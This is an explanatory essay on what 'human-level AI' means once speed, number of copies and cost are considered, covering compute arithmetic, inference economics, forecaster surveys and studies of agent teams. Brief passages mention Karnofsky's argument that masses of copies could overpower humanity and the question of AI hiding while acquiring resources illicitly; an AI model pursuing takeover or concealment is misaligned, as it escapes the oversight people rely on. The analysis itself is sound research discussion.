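# What "human-level AI" means when speed, number of copies and cost differ

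## What the phrase "human-level AI" leaves open

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly what a human can do. The phrase, like its near-synonym artificial general intelligence (AGI), refers to a point in AI development. Forecasters predict when it will be reached, several AI companies name it as their goal, and many arguments about risk start from it. The comparison is with a person, who works at a more or less fixed speed, exists only once and earns a wage that varies within limits. None of this is true of software. Two AI systems could answer every question equally well while one worked a hundred times faster, ran as a million copies or cost a million times as much.

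### Models, copies and compute

Most current AI systems use a trained model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers. To train a model, developers have a computer process a huge body of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the numbers until the model's outputs come close to what the developers want. This computation is called training compute, and the developer uses it once for each model.

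To use the model, someone loads the file onto chips and gives it an input, and the chips calculate an output. The computation this takes is called inference compute, and every further use takes more of it. A copy is one running instance of the model, working on its own task or on part of a shared one. A developer who wants a second copy runs the same file again and pays for the extra inference compute, without repeating the training. The cost of training is therefore spread over all the work the copies do. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, training adds ten cents to the cost of each hour of work if the copies work ten billion hours in total, and $1 million if they work a thousand.

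Training one surgeon does not yield a second, but Gubrud (1997) wrote in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races, that a thinking machine and its software can be copied without a "20-year educational process", in numbers limited only by manufacturing capacity. Gubrud added that such a machine would take no breaks and never tire, and that the active parts of computers already passed signals a million times faster than neurons do.

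That last ratio is a poor guide to how fast a machine thinks or how soon it finishes a piece of work, because a chip may need a great many signals to do what a brain does with a few. Still, there is no reason to expect software to run at human speed. Unlike a brain, a model can run on faster chips, or on more chips that share each calculation, and give the same answers sooner, up to the limits of the hardware.

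### Four quantities and how they connect

*Quality of work* is how good a system's results are compared with a human's on the same task. In most uses, "human-level" specifies only this.

*Thinking speed* is the number of hours of human-equivalent work that one copy does per hour of clock time. If a copy takes one hour to write a report that would take a person 40 hours, its thinking speed is 40. The *number of copies* is how many run at once. *Cost per task* is the total spent to complete one task, including failed attempts and any experiments. It is compared with the human cost, which is what an employer would pay a qualified person for the same task.

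Suppose *n* copies run at once, each thinking at *s* times human speed and costing *c* dollars per clock hour. Together they do *n* × *s* human-equivalent hours of work per clock hour, and each human-equivalent hour costs *c* ÷ *s* dollars. This price does not depend on *n*, so a definition that caps it does not limit the number of copies. It also allows any speed, as long as *c* rises in proportion to *s*.

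Lower quality raises cost because failed attempts have to be repeated. Suppose a task takes a person *h* hours, and a copy succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts. If failures are easy to spot and each attempt is independent of the last, a success takes 1 ÷ *p* attempts on average, and the expected cost per task is *h* × *c* ÷ (*s* × *p*). A copy that succeeds one time in four therefore costs four times as much per task as one that always succeeds at the same speed and hourly price.

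### Three systems with equally good answers

Three imaginary systems show how much "human-level" machines can differ. The first costs ten billion dollars a year. That price comes from AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, which asks whether a machine that reproduces human behavior at that price should count as human-level. In this comparison, all three systems produce work of the same quality, succeed at the first attempt and run around the clock, and training costs are excluded.

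| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Thinking speed | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Cost of the whole system per clock hour | about $1.14 million | $1 million | $100 |
| Human-equivalent hours of work per clock hour | 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Cost per human-equivalent hour | about $1.14 million | $1 | $1 |

B and C both cost one dollar per hour of human-equivalent work, but B does 10,000 times as much of it per clock hour. If a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, C does the work of about 440 employees, the size of a mid-sized company, and B does the work of about 4.4 million.

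A costs $10 billion a year in total and B costs nearly as much, about $8.8 billion. For that money, A supplies as many hours of work as four or five employees.

C is faster than B on work that can't be divided, which the totals don't show. If a project would take a person 1,000 hours and can't be split up, C finishes it in ten hours, while a single copy in B needs 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of running day and night. B is faster on a million separate one-hour tasks, finishing them in an hour while C takes almost 14 months.

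### What the definitions fix

Gubrud's paper contains one of the earliest definitions of AGI. It covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. This sets a minimum speed, so B and C both qualify, but the minimum is loose because the speed of a brain could mean the rate at which neurons fire or the rate at which a person gets work done. The definition leaves out cost and number, though Gubrud's argument depends on them. Gubrud held that people, more than materials or technology, determine how much a country can produce and how large a war it can fight. Machines that replace people would lift that limit only if they were plentiful.

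Later definitions mostly drop speed as well. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organization that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also describes a 2023 scale from Google DeepMind that runs from matching unskilled humans to outperforming all skilled ones. Both definitions measure the quality and breadth of the work. The briefing also mentions economic definitions, such as $100 billion in profits, which depend indirectly on quantity and price. System A could never reach that mark, however good its answers, because it costs $10 billion a year to run and produces only as much as a handful of people.

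AI Impacts distinguishes two common meanings of "human-level AI" that differ on cost. The term can mean a machine that reproduces what a human does at any cost and speed, or one that could replace a human because it is as cheap and can be used in the same situations. (The page dates from January 2014, but its current wording is from an August 2022 revision.) AI Impacts applies the any-cost meaning to how people will react to the arrival of human-level AI, and to whether such an AI would use illicit means to get resources and cause destruction. It applies the human-cost meaning to whether AI replaces workers, whether the economy grows very fast, and whether legitimate AI development speeds up into an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

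This sorting is useful but incomplete. System C easily meets the human-cost test, but 440 extra workers would not transform an economy. At a dollar an hour, buyers would probably keep ordering copies of C until, after some years, there were millions. In the meantime, the supply of chips limits how many copies anyone can run, and scarcity pushes the price up. Cost also matters for illicit behavior, because an AI that needs $10 billion a year of computing would have trouble hiding.

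On the same page, AI Impacts also asks whether the machine must be available in some particular quantity, and leaves the question open. It then imagines AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price. Because buyers have accepted lower quality to save money, it is hard to say whether the AI has reached human level at hairdressing. The human-cost meaning includes speed only by implication, since a machine interpreter that takes a day over each sentence can't be used in the same situations as a human one, whatever its price.

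Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, made the complaint more bluntly a year later in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015). Grace argued that a machine that matches human thinking at any cost could plausibly come years before one that does so at a human price, and should be much less exciting economically. Grace thought people often imagine the two arriving together simply because they lack separate words for them. It is hard to say how long the gap would last. AI Impacts noted that few applications at the time cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggested a short gap, but also that an early human-level system might be much slower than a person as well as more expensive.

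### The survey definition

The definition behind the best-known forecasts does cover cost. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition included price because AI would have profound social consequences if machines could do all tasks more cost-effectively.

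Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put the same wording to researchers again in October 2023 and published the results in 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents were to ignore aspects of a task for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". AI Impacts has since released results from a 2024 round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. That round very likely used the same definition, since Grace states in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the questions have been almost entirely identical every year. Other forecasters have borrowed the definition too, including a separate group described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of whom expected machines of this kind by 2030.

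In the notation above, "more cheaply" means that *c* ÷ *s* must be lower than a human wage. A fails because its ratio is many thousands of times too high. B and C both pass, so the definition does not distinguish them. Respondents could take "better" to include speed, but the question does not require it. The instruction about feasibility is meant to exclude the number of copies, because machines that could be built need not exist in any quantity.

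This matters when people use the forecasts to argue about consequences. Grace and colleagues also asked about an intelligence explosion, and the argument they gave respondents begins with AI systems doing nearly all research and development. Meeting that condition depends on how much work AI does. A laboratory with system B might meet it, while one with system C would have only a few hundred extra researchers.

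The 2023 results also give some reason to think that respondents fill such gaps in different ways. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about every task and others about every occupation, with the same condition on quality and price. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone for tasks by 2047 and the one for occupations by 2116. The questions also differed in other ways, including that the one on all occupations followed several about particular jobs, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. But if a change from "tasks" to "occupations" can go with a 69-year difference, an unstated assumption about speed or number of copies could plausibly move the answers too.

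A newer survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, is more exact about price. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its inference cost may be no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labor. For work that costs $50 an hour when a person does it, the limit is $250, whereas the older survey's definition would require less than $50. Training compute does not count toward the limit. Although customers must be able to buy the system, one copy running at human speed would satisfy the wording. A few other proposals name a time limit or a share of the available compute, but most do not.

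### Uneven skills

The phrase also leaves open how good the AI's work is, because an AI's skills develop at different rates. By the time its weakest skill reaches the human level, many others are far past it. Grace's example is that a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been much better than any person at arithmetic. Our World in Data concludes that even the first AI to match humans in every domain would be "quite superhuman in many ways".

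Some unevenness across abilities seems inherent. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa. In the same article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, since different abilities can work against each other even within one mind.

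An AI could also be called human-level when it is competitive with a human overall, stronger in some skills and weaker in others. AI Impacts considers this definition but finds it hard to make meaningful. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so if price were the standard, a microscope might be superhuman. AI Impacts therefore keeps to "at least as good as a human", but warns that predictions about such an AI may start to come true before any system strictly qualifies.

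Thinking speed is uneven in the same way. An image generator produces in seconds a picture that would take a painter days, but the same system may be no faster than a person on a task where it has to wait for a reply. A single figure such as C's 100 is therefore an average over some mix of work, and the slow parts lower it a lot. If a copy does 90 hours of a 100-hour project a thousand times faster than a person and the other 10 at human speed, the whole project takes just over ten hours, so its thinking speed on that project is about 10.

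## How many copies can run, and how fast, on given hardware

A developer with a fixed set of chips can run many copies of a model slowly or fewer copies faster. A simple equation describes the trade-off. Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Let *C* be the number of these that the chips perform per second, and *f* the number that an AI needs for one second of thought at human speed. A copy with thinking speed *s* gets through *s* seconds of such thought every second, so it uses *s* × *f* operations per second. If *N* copies share all the computation, then

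*N* × *s* × *f* = *C*.

If *C* is 10²¹ operations per second and *f* is 10¹⁵, then *N* × *s* is one million. The developer can run a million copies at human speed or 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed, and either way gets a million human-equivalent hours of work per clock hour. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so this *C* corresponds to a million H100s running at full capacity. This *f* is a common guess at how much computation a human brain does, but an AI might need far more or far less.

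If *f* rises a hundredfold, to 10¹⁷, the product falls to 10,000. The same chips can then run 10,000 copies at human speed, or 100 copies at 100 times human speed.

Developers often accept a higher *f* because many models give better answers when they compute for longer. But this means fewer copies can run on the same chips, as Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The chips that trained a model can afterwards run copies of it, and the number of copies determines how much the model can do on its first day. If a developer improves a model by spending 100 times more inference compute on each task, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. By Ord's rule of thumb, this improves the model about as much as 25 times more training compute would. Ord also expects the extra inference to raise the price of the first human-level systems, perhaps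 above that of human labor for a while.

Using more computation per problem can reduce either the number of copies, *N*, or their speed, *s*. If the AI makes a hundred attempts at each problem in parallel, the chips can work on only a hundredth as many problems at once, at the same speed. If it instead follows one line of reasoning a hundred times longer, the number of copies can stay the same, but each takes a hundred times as long to finish a problem.

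The loss need not be permanent or apply to every task. Ord points out that a user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a hard mathematics problem and no extra on an easy question, so *f* is an average over a mix of work. Developers can also train a new model to give immediately the answers that the old one reached only after long computation, which makes copies cheap to run again. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, by repeatedly training on the results of its own search through possible moves.

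### Estimates from training runs and chip stocks

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that training a human-level model takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the model could instead use that amount of computation to run several hundred million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky offered as a reason to think that even human-level AI could overpower humanity.

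The number of copies that can run at once on the chips used for training depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, those chips can run about 300 million copies continuously. If it took three months, the developer must have had four times as many chips, enough to run over a billion copies.

Karnofsky adapted both inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computation that human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the brain. His figure for the computation needed to run each copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate would give about 30 million copies. His figure for training is about ten times the computation Cotra expected to be available in 2036. If training took only 10²⁶ FLOP, the same amount of computation would run about 32,000 copies for a year, using Karnofsky's figure for each copy.

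In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He expects that the resources used to train it could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases the number of copies on the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027, and adds that the response time of the physical world or of other software may limit how fast the copies work.

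These figures imply a low *f*. A million copies at 10 to 100 times human speed do 10 to 100 million human-equivalent hours of work per clock hour. At an *f* of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second of thought, that would take 10 to 100 million H100s running at full speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) puts the world's total AI computing power at around 20 million H100 equivalents. A cluster of a million H100s could run these copies if *f* were between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴.

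There is some evidence that *f* is that low, at least for work that models can already do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) combined an estimate that OpenAI used roughly 480,000 H100 equivalents to run models with data on how many messages users exchange with ChatGPT. These suggested that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (short words or parts of words) a day.

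Epoch AI then converted tokens into human work in two ways. The first used the speed at which people think, around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million workers. The second used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, which was between 100,000 and 1 million. This gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two into an estimate of about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the models can do.

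Epoch AI assumed that each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Multiplying this by the tokens needed for an hour of software work gives an *f* of roughly 3 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁴. The brain-based figure of 10¹⁵ is above this range, and with it the same hardware would support only about 100,000 copies running around the clock. Epoch AI describes this as 500 times fewer than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times 100,000. Even 70 overstates the gap, because the 7 million copies work eight-hour days. If the brain-based copies are also counted in eight-hour shifts, there are about 350,000 of them, 20 times fewer than 7 million.

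Milkweed's *Compute as People* instead uses market prices to estimate that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work, again only on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, the roughly 4 million H100 equivalents in the world at the end of 2024 could do the work of at most 8 million people at a time, compared with about a billion knowledge workers worldwide. With the newer total of 20 million chips, the limit would be 40 million.

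The March 2026 blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimated that 6.8 million AI workers could run worldwide. Epoch AI's estimate was similar but covered only one company. The post also assumed that each worker writes 57.6 million tokens a month, or 360,000 per working hour, which is 12 times the human thinking rate that Epoch AI used. One of its three methods divided AI providers' revenue by the price of those tokens, which measures how much work customers buy rather than how much the chips could do.

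AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing resources. This depends on large gains in algorithmic efficiency, which would lower *f*.

Converting all of these to the same unit makes them easier to compare.

| Estimate | Main inputs | Human-equivalent hours per clock hour |
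|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 10³⁰ FLOP used over a year; *f* = 10¹⁴ | about 300 million |
| Amodei | A training cluster of about 2027; millions of copies at 10–100 times human speed | tens to hundreds of millions |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's computing at the end of 2027 | 50 million |
| Milkweed | 4 million H100s, the world total at the end of 2024 | at most 8 million |
| Epoch AI, from tokens | 480,000 H100s at OpenAI in 2025 | about 2.3 million |
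| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | World total in early 2026; 160 working hours a month | about 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI, from the brain | The same 480,000 H100s; *f* = 10¹⁵ | about 100,000 |

The three largest numbers are for future hardware. The others differ mostly because of *f*, or the token count used in its place. Estimates of *C* are much firmer because analysts can count chips.

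### Why one copy can't use a whole chip

The equation holds by definition as long as *C* counts the operations the chips actually perform. Treating *C* as fixed is misleading, because the useful computation a chip delivers depends on how many copies it serves.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers in its file) from memory and do about two operations with each. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, modeled how long this takes. In the simplest case, one chip holds a model of *P* parameters that take up *q* bytes each. The chip reads *M* bytes per second from memory, performs *A* operations per second and serves a batch of *b* requests together. The time per token is whichever of these is longer:

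- fetching the parameters: *q* × *P* ÷ *M*
- doing the arithmetic: 2 × *P* × *b* ÷ *A*

At its theoretical best, an H100 chip reads 3.3 trillion bytes per second and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on one-byte numbers. If it runs a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, reading the parameters takes 21 milliseconds for each token. The arithmetic for one request takes 0.07 milliseconds per token, so a chip that serves a single request spends nearly all its time reading memory and produces at most 47 tokens per second.

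The fetching time doesn't depend on *b*, because the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for every request in the batch. The arithmetic for up to about 300 requests fits into the same 21 milliseconds, so each request still receives 47 tokens per second, as a single request does. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost almost $12 with one request and about 4 cents with 300. In larger batches, every request slows down and the cost per token stops falling. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) describes the same effect for one large component of a model, where sharing a memory read among 256 pieces of text reduces the reading needed for each by a factor of about 256.

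So a chip that runs one copy can run 299 more without slowing the first. Removing those 299 doesn't make the remaining copy any faster, although the equation wrongly implies that it would run 300 times faster.

A copy deep into a long task can cost much more per token than one that has just started. For each request, the chips also store intermediate results about the text so far, which other requests can't share, and read them back for every new token. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, whose parameters take up 244 gigabytes. When a request has reached 100,000 tokens, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of its stored results for each new token. With more than about seven such requests in a batch, the chips read more data from stored results than from the parameters. Reading the stored results alone costs about $6 per million tokens, although newer designs such as DeepSeek-V3 store far less.

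### How fast a single copy can go

A provider can speed up one copy by dividing the model among several chips, so that each fetches only part of it. The chips then have to exchange results several times in each layer, and these exchanges take longer as the number of chips grows.

In Erdil's simplified formula for this case, fetching time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, while communication time grows roughly with the square root of that number. For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 80 layers, generation is fastest on 26 H100s, at 234 tokens per second. Fetching then takes about 1.6 milliseconds per token and communication about 2.6. Buying more than 26 H100s for one copy makes it slower. With 100, fetching would take only 0.4 milliseconds but communication would take 5.8, and the speed would drop to about 160 tokens per second.

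Erdil's full model adds more realistic delays. It also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all at once. This software technique loosens the one-token-at-a-time limit and can double the speed at the same cost. The full model gives the following speeds on H100s that rent for $2 an hour.

| Model | Highest speed (tokens per second) | Economical speed (tokens per second) | Cost per million tokens at economical speed |
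|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 116 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4 (reported design) | 106 | 61 | $4.53 |

The economical speed is the speed providers should choose if customers value speed about as much as market data suggest. In every row, the highest speed is at most twice the economical speed, even though Erdil ignored cost when calculating the highest speed.

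Larger models are slower. As a rule of thumb, if a model uses all its parameters for every token, its top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count, so a model four times as large has half the top speed.

Better chips have mostly made copies cheaper and only a little faster. Across the three Nvidia generations that Erdil compared, the speed available at a given cost per token rose by about 25% each time, while the number of chips needed halved. Groq's chips, which are built differently, read memory up to 24 times faster than an H100, but they generated text only two to three times faster than the quickest service on Nvidia hardware, because memory is only one source of delay.

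### What faster service costs

Anthropic sells Claude Opus 5.5 at several levels of service, and the answers are equally good at each. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a million output tokens at $10 for batch processing, where the customer waits until capacity is free, $20 at standard speed, and $40 in fast mode. According to *Fast mode*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, fast mode makes a model up to 2.5 times faster with a configuration that "prioritizes speed over cost efficiency". Anthropic recommends fast mode for interactive work and standard speed for long autonomous tasks.

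In fast mode, the price per token doubles and each copy writes more tokens per hour, so the hourly cost of running a copy more than doubles. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) lists the output speed of Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, as 52.8 tokens per second, or about 190,000 an hour. At $25 per million tokens, a copy that writes continuously costs $4.75 an hour, excluding input. In fast mode, it writes up to 475,000 tokens an hour at $50 per million, which costs almost $24.

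With $1,000 an hour, a customer can therefore run about 210 copies at standard speed or 42 in fast mode. Since each fast copy is 2.5 times as fast, the equation gives 84 fast copies. The customer gets half that number, and total output is also half as much, at 20 million tokens an hour instead of 40 million.

This is probably because the provider serves smaller batches or spreads each request over more chips. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a reseller's page, says only that fast mode "allocates more compute" to each request. A posted price also includes a profit margin, and customers in a hurry may be willing to pay more. The premium has changed quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that the same 2.5-fold speedup cost up to six times the standard rate when fast mode first appeared in February 2026.

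### From tokens and agent-hours to human-hours

To convert these speeds from tokens per second into a thinking speed, *s*, we need to know how many tokens the AI needs for an hour of human work. If human thought runs at about 8 tokens per second, as Epoch AI estimates, Opus 5 at standard speed thinks six times as fast as a person. But if it needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did on hour-long software tasks, it thinks between 0.2 and 2 times as fast as a person, or between 0.5 and 5 times in fast mode.

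The lower figures are rough, since they combine one model's speed with another's use of tokens. They would be too low if many of those tokens were input, which chips can process in parallel. Still, they are a reason to be careful with claims like Amodei's 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027 equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second, which implies that humans think at 10 words per second. With Epoch AI's figure of 380 words per minute for human thought, the same output would be almost 80 times human speed.

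The same problem affects counts of agents, which are copies that work toward a goal on their own, using tools such as search. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports that the company's agents found a previously unknown group of enzymes while searching DNA data. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, or about 19,950 agent-hours in total. One person working 2,000 hours a year would work that many hours in about ten years, but the two are not necessarily equal amounts of work.

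That is right only if *s* was 1. If the agents' thinking speed was between 0.2 and 2, they did 2 to 20 person-years of work, and if it was 10, they did 100. It is also unclear how much of the work contributed to the result. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, the search depended on one agent that noticed a pattern of DNA repeats by eye. Many of the others may have found nothing, repeated each other's work or spent time waiting for a database. People might have searched differently, for example by writing a program to look for repeats, and a lucky biologist might have needed a week. Anthropic's scientists also contributed, though the company says they gave only high-level direction.

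The count of agent-hours shows how parallel the work was. One agent would have had to run continuously for more than two years to put in as many hours, and no single line of reasoning in the search can have lasted longer than 21 hours. To learn how many hours skilled people would need to get the same result, someone would have to time them on the same task.

### Which quantities can vary freely

Speed, number of copies and cost can vary almost independently across all the AI systems that someone might build, but a developer who has chosen a model and a type of chip has less freedom. The developer can still run twice as many copies at the same cost per token by using twice as many chips. However, even a modest increase in the speed of each copy raises the cost of every token, and beyond some point spending more can't make the copies any faster.

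For such a developer, the equation gives an upper limit on *N* × *s*, but the hardware can't run every combination within that limit. The example at the start had a million copies at human speed or 10,000 at 100 times human speed. Even at Epoch AI's 8 tokens per second for human thought, each fast copy would have to write more than 800 tokens per second. In Erdil's simplified formula, an H100 system can reach that speed with the small Llama 3 8B, whose maximum is 966 tokens per second, but not with the 70-billion-parameter version, whose maximum is 234. If human-level work takes a large model, the developer could run the million copies but not the 10,000 fast ones. Running the fast copies would require different chips, a smaller model that works equally well, or a model that needs fewer tokens for the same task.

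## When more copies can replace faster thinking or greater ability

Current hardware makes it much easier to run more copies than to run faster ones. Whether that is a limitation depends on the work. Writers on AI often combine the number of copies and their speed into a single figure, such as "equivalent workers". The simplest version is *N* × *s*, the number of copies times their speed. This product gives the human-equivalent hours that a system works per clock hour, but it can be used to predict when a job will finish only if the copies can share out the whole job.

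### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs on several processors, and the same formula works for copies of an AI. Suppose a job takes *W* hours of thought at human speed. In a fraction *σ* of it, each step depends on the one before, and copies can do the rest at the same time. *N* copies with thinking speed *s* then need

*T* = *W* × (*σ* ÷ *s* + (1 − *σ*) ÷ (*N* × *s*)) hours.

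Higher speed shortens both the sequential and the parallel parts of the job, while more copies shorten only the parallel part. The table shows this for a job with 100 hours of thought, 10 of which have to happen in sequence. The last column adds an experiment that takes five hours regardless of thinking speed.

| | Thought only | With the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 100 hours | 105 hours |
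| 100 copies at human speed | 10.9 hours | 15.9 hours |
| 10 copies at 10 times human speed | 1.9 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 1 copy at 100 times human speed | 1 hour | 6 hours |

Each of the three AI systems counts as 100 equivalent workers, yet excluding the experiment, the slowest takes almost 11 times as long as the fastest. Even a million copies working at human speed would need ten hours.

The experiment narrows the gap to less than a factor of three. It also means that further speed would save little time, since a copy that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person would finish in 5.1 hours instead of 6.

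The formula assumes that copies lose no effort to coordination. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a paper on the design of AI systems, adds a factor for this loss. In its example, agents reviewing a program can divide 80% of the work between them and lose 20% of their effort to coordination. Four agents then finish 2.2 times as fast as one, and 16 finish 3.8 times as fast. Adding more agents can never make the review more than five times as fast.

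### Diminishing returns to more researchers

Nobody can list the steps of a large research program in advance, so economists who study research often use a rougher formula. They assume that *N* researchers make as much progress as one researcher who works *N*^λ times as fast, where λ is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, ten researchers match one who works ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes 100 researchers, and if λ is 0.4, it takes about 316. λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work or have to spend effort coordinating.

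Under this formula, *N* copies that each think *s* times as fast as a person are worth *s* × *N*^λ. This merges speed and number into one figure, but only for a given λ, and λ may change with the size of the group. In the 100-hour job, the λ that fits the result for copies at human speed is 0.72 with ten copies, 0.48 with 100 and 0.25 with 10,000. An estimate of λ from human research teams could therefore be far too high for a company that runs millions of copies.

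### What teams of agents achieve

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, directly compared using more copies with thinking for longer. They trained a model to work as a team, in which one copy leads and can bring in up to eight others. They gave the same tasks to the team, to a single copy that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team, and to eight copies that worked separately, after which the model chose one of their answers.

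The average scores were similar. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, a single copy without extra thinking scored 23.8%, the team 39.0%, the copy that thought for longer 38.8% and the eight separate copies 34.8%. But the team needed only 48 minutes per proof, compared with 132 for the single copy that thought for longer, and across 12 sets of tasks it took about a third as long. (Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from token counts and tool use, to exclude delays from busy servers.)

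If nine copies finish the same amount of computation three times as fast as one copy, λ is about 0.5. The speedup is less than ninefold because, much as in Amdahl's law, some steps can't start until others finish. On most tasks, the longest chain of these dependent steps accounted for between 26% and 50% of the team's tokens.

The team of eight hires did worse than a single copy on two of three sets of programming tasks. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure and found even larger differences between kinds of work. The best team scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily, while the worst scored 70% lower on a planning game in which each step restricts the next. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less. A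 developer who pays for more computing when adding copies might see smaller losses.

Larger teams also spend more effort on coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building software became more efficient as the team first grew, but beyond some size the effort of coordinating outweighed the benefit. The paper takes its title from a classic book on why adding programmers can delay a late project.

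### A software project that divided well

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used copies of Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), translating the 535,496 lines would have taken three engineers who knew the program an estimated year or so. About 64 copies did it in 11 days, for roughly $165,000. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

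If all 64 copies ran throughout, they worked for almost 17,000 hours in total on a job that Sumner estimates would take about 6,000 human hours. Each copy's thinking speed was therefore roughly 0.36 times a human's, and one copy working alone would have needed nearly two years.

The project was easy to divide. The old program already defined what each of its 1,448 files had to do, so copies could translate them separately. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked for either language, so the copies could find out whether their code was right without asking Sumner.

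Even so, some of the work had to be done in order. Sumner first spent three hours with Claude on rules for the translation, then tried them on three files. Within about two minutes of starting the full run, copies began interfering with one another's unsaved work, and Sumner had to ban the commands responsible.

Once that was fixed, the copies added about 758,000 lines in nine hours on May 4, none of which worked yet. Most of the remaining ten days went to repairs. The program had to compile before it could start, and it had to start before the copies could test it. Slow disks and crashes of the shared machine caused further delays that more copies would not have shortened.

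### When more attempts can replace ability

Copies can also attempt the same problem separately to raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* for *K* attempts. With 100 attempts, it is 63% if *p* is 1%, but only 1% if *p* is 0.01%.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether more copies can replace greater ability, using models that are now long out of date. They gave some models up to 10,000 attempts per problem, and the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising over the whole range. On a set of real software faults, one open model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which used stronger models, fixed 43% with one attempt, so in this case copies did replace ability.

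That worked because automatic tests could pick out the correct repairs. Brown and colleagues also tried selecting answers without such tests, either by taking the most common answer or by using another model to score the answers. Both methods stopped improving somewhere between 100 and several hundred attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the share that the best selection method got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

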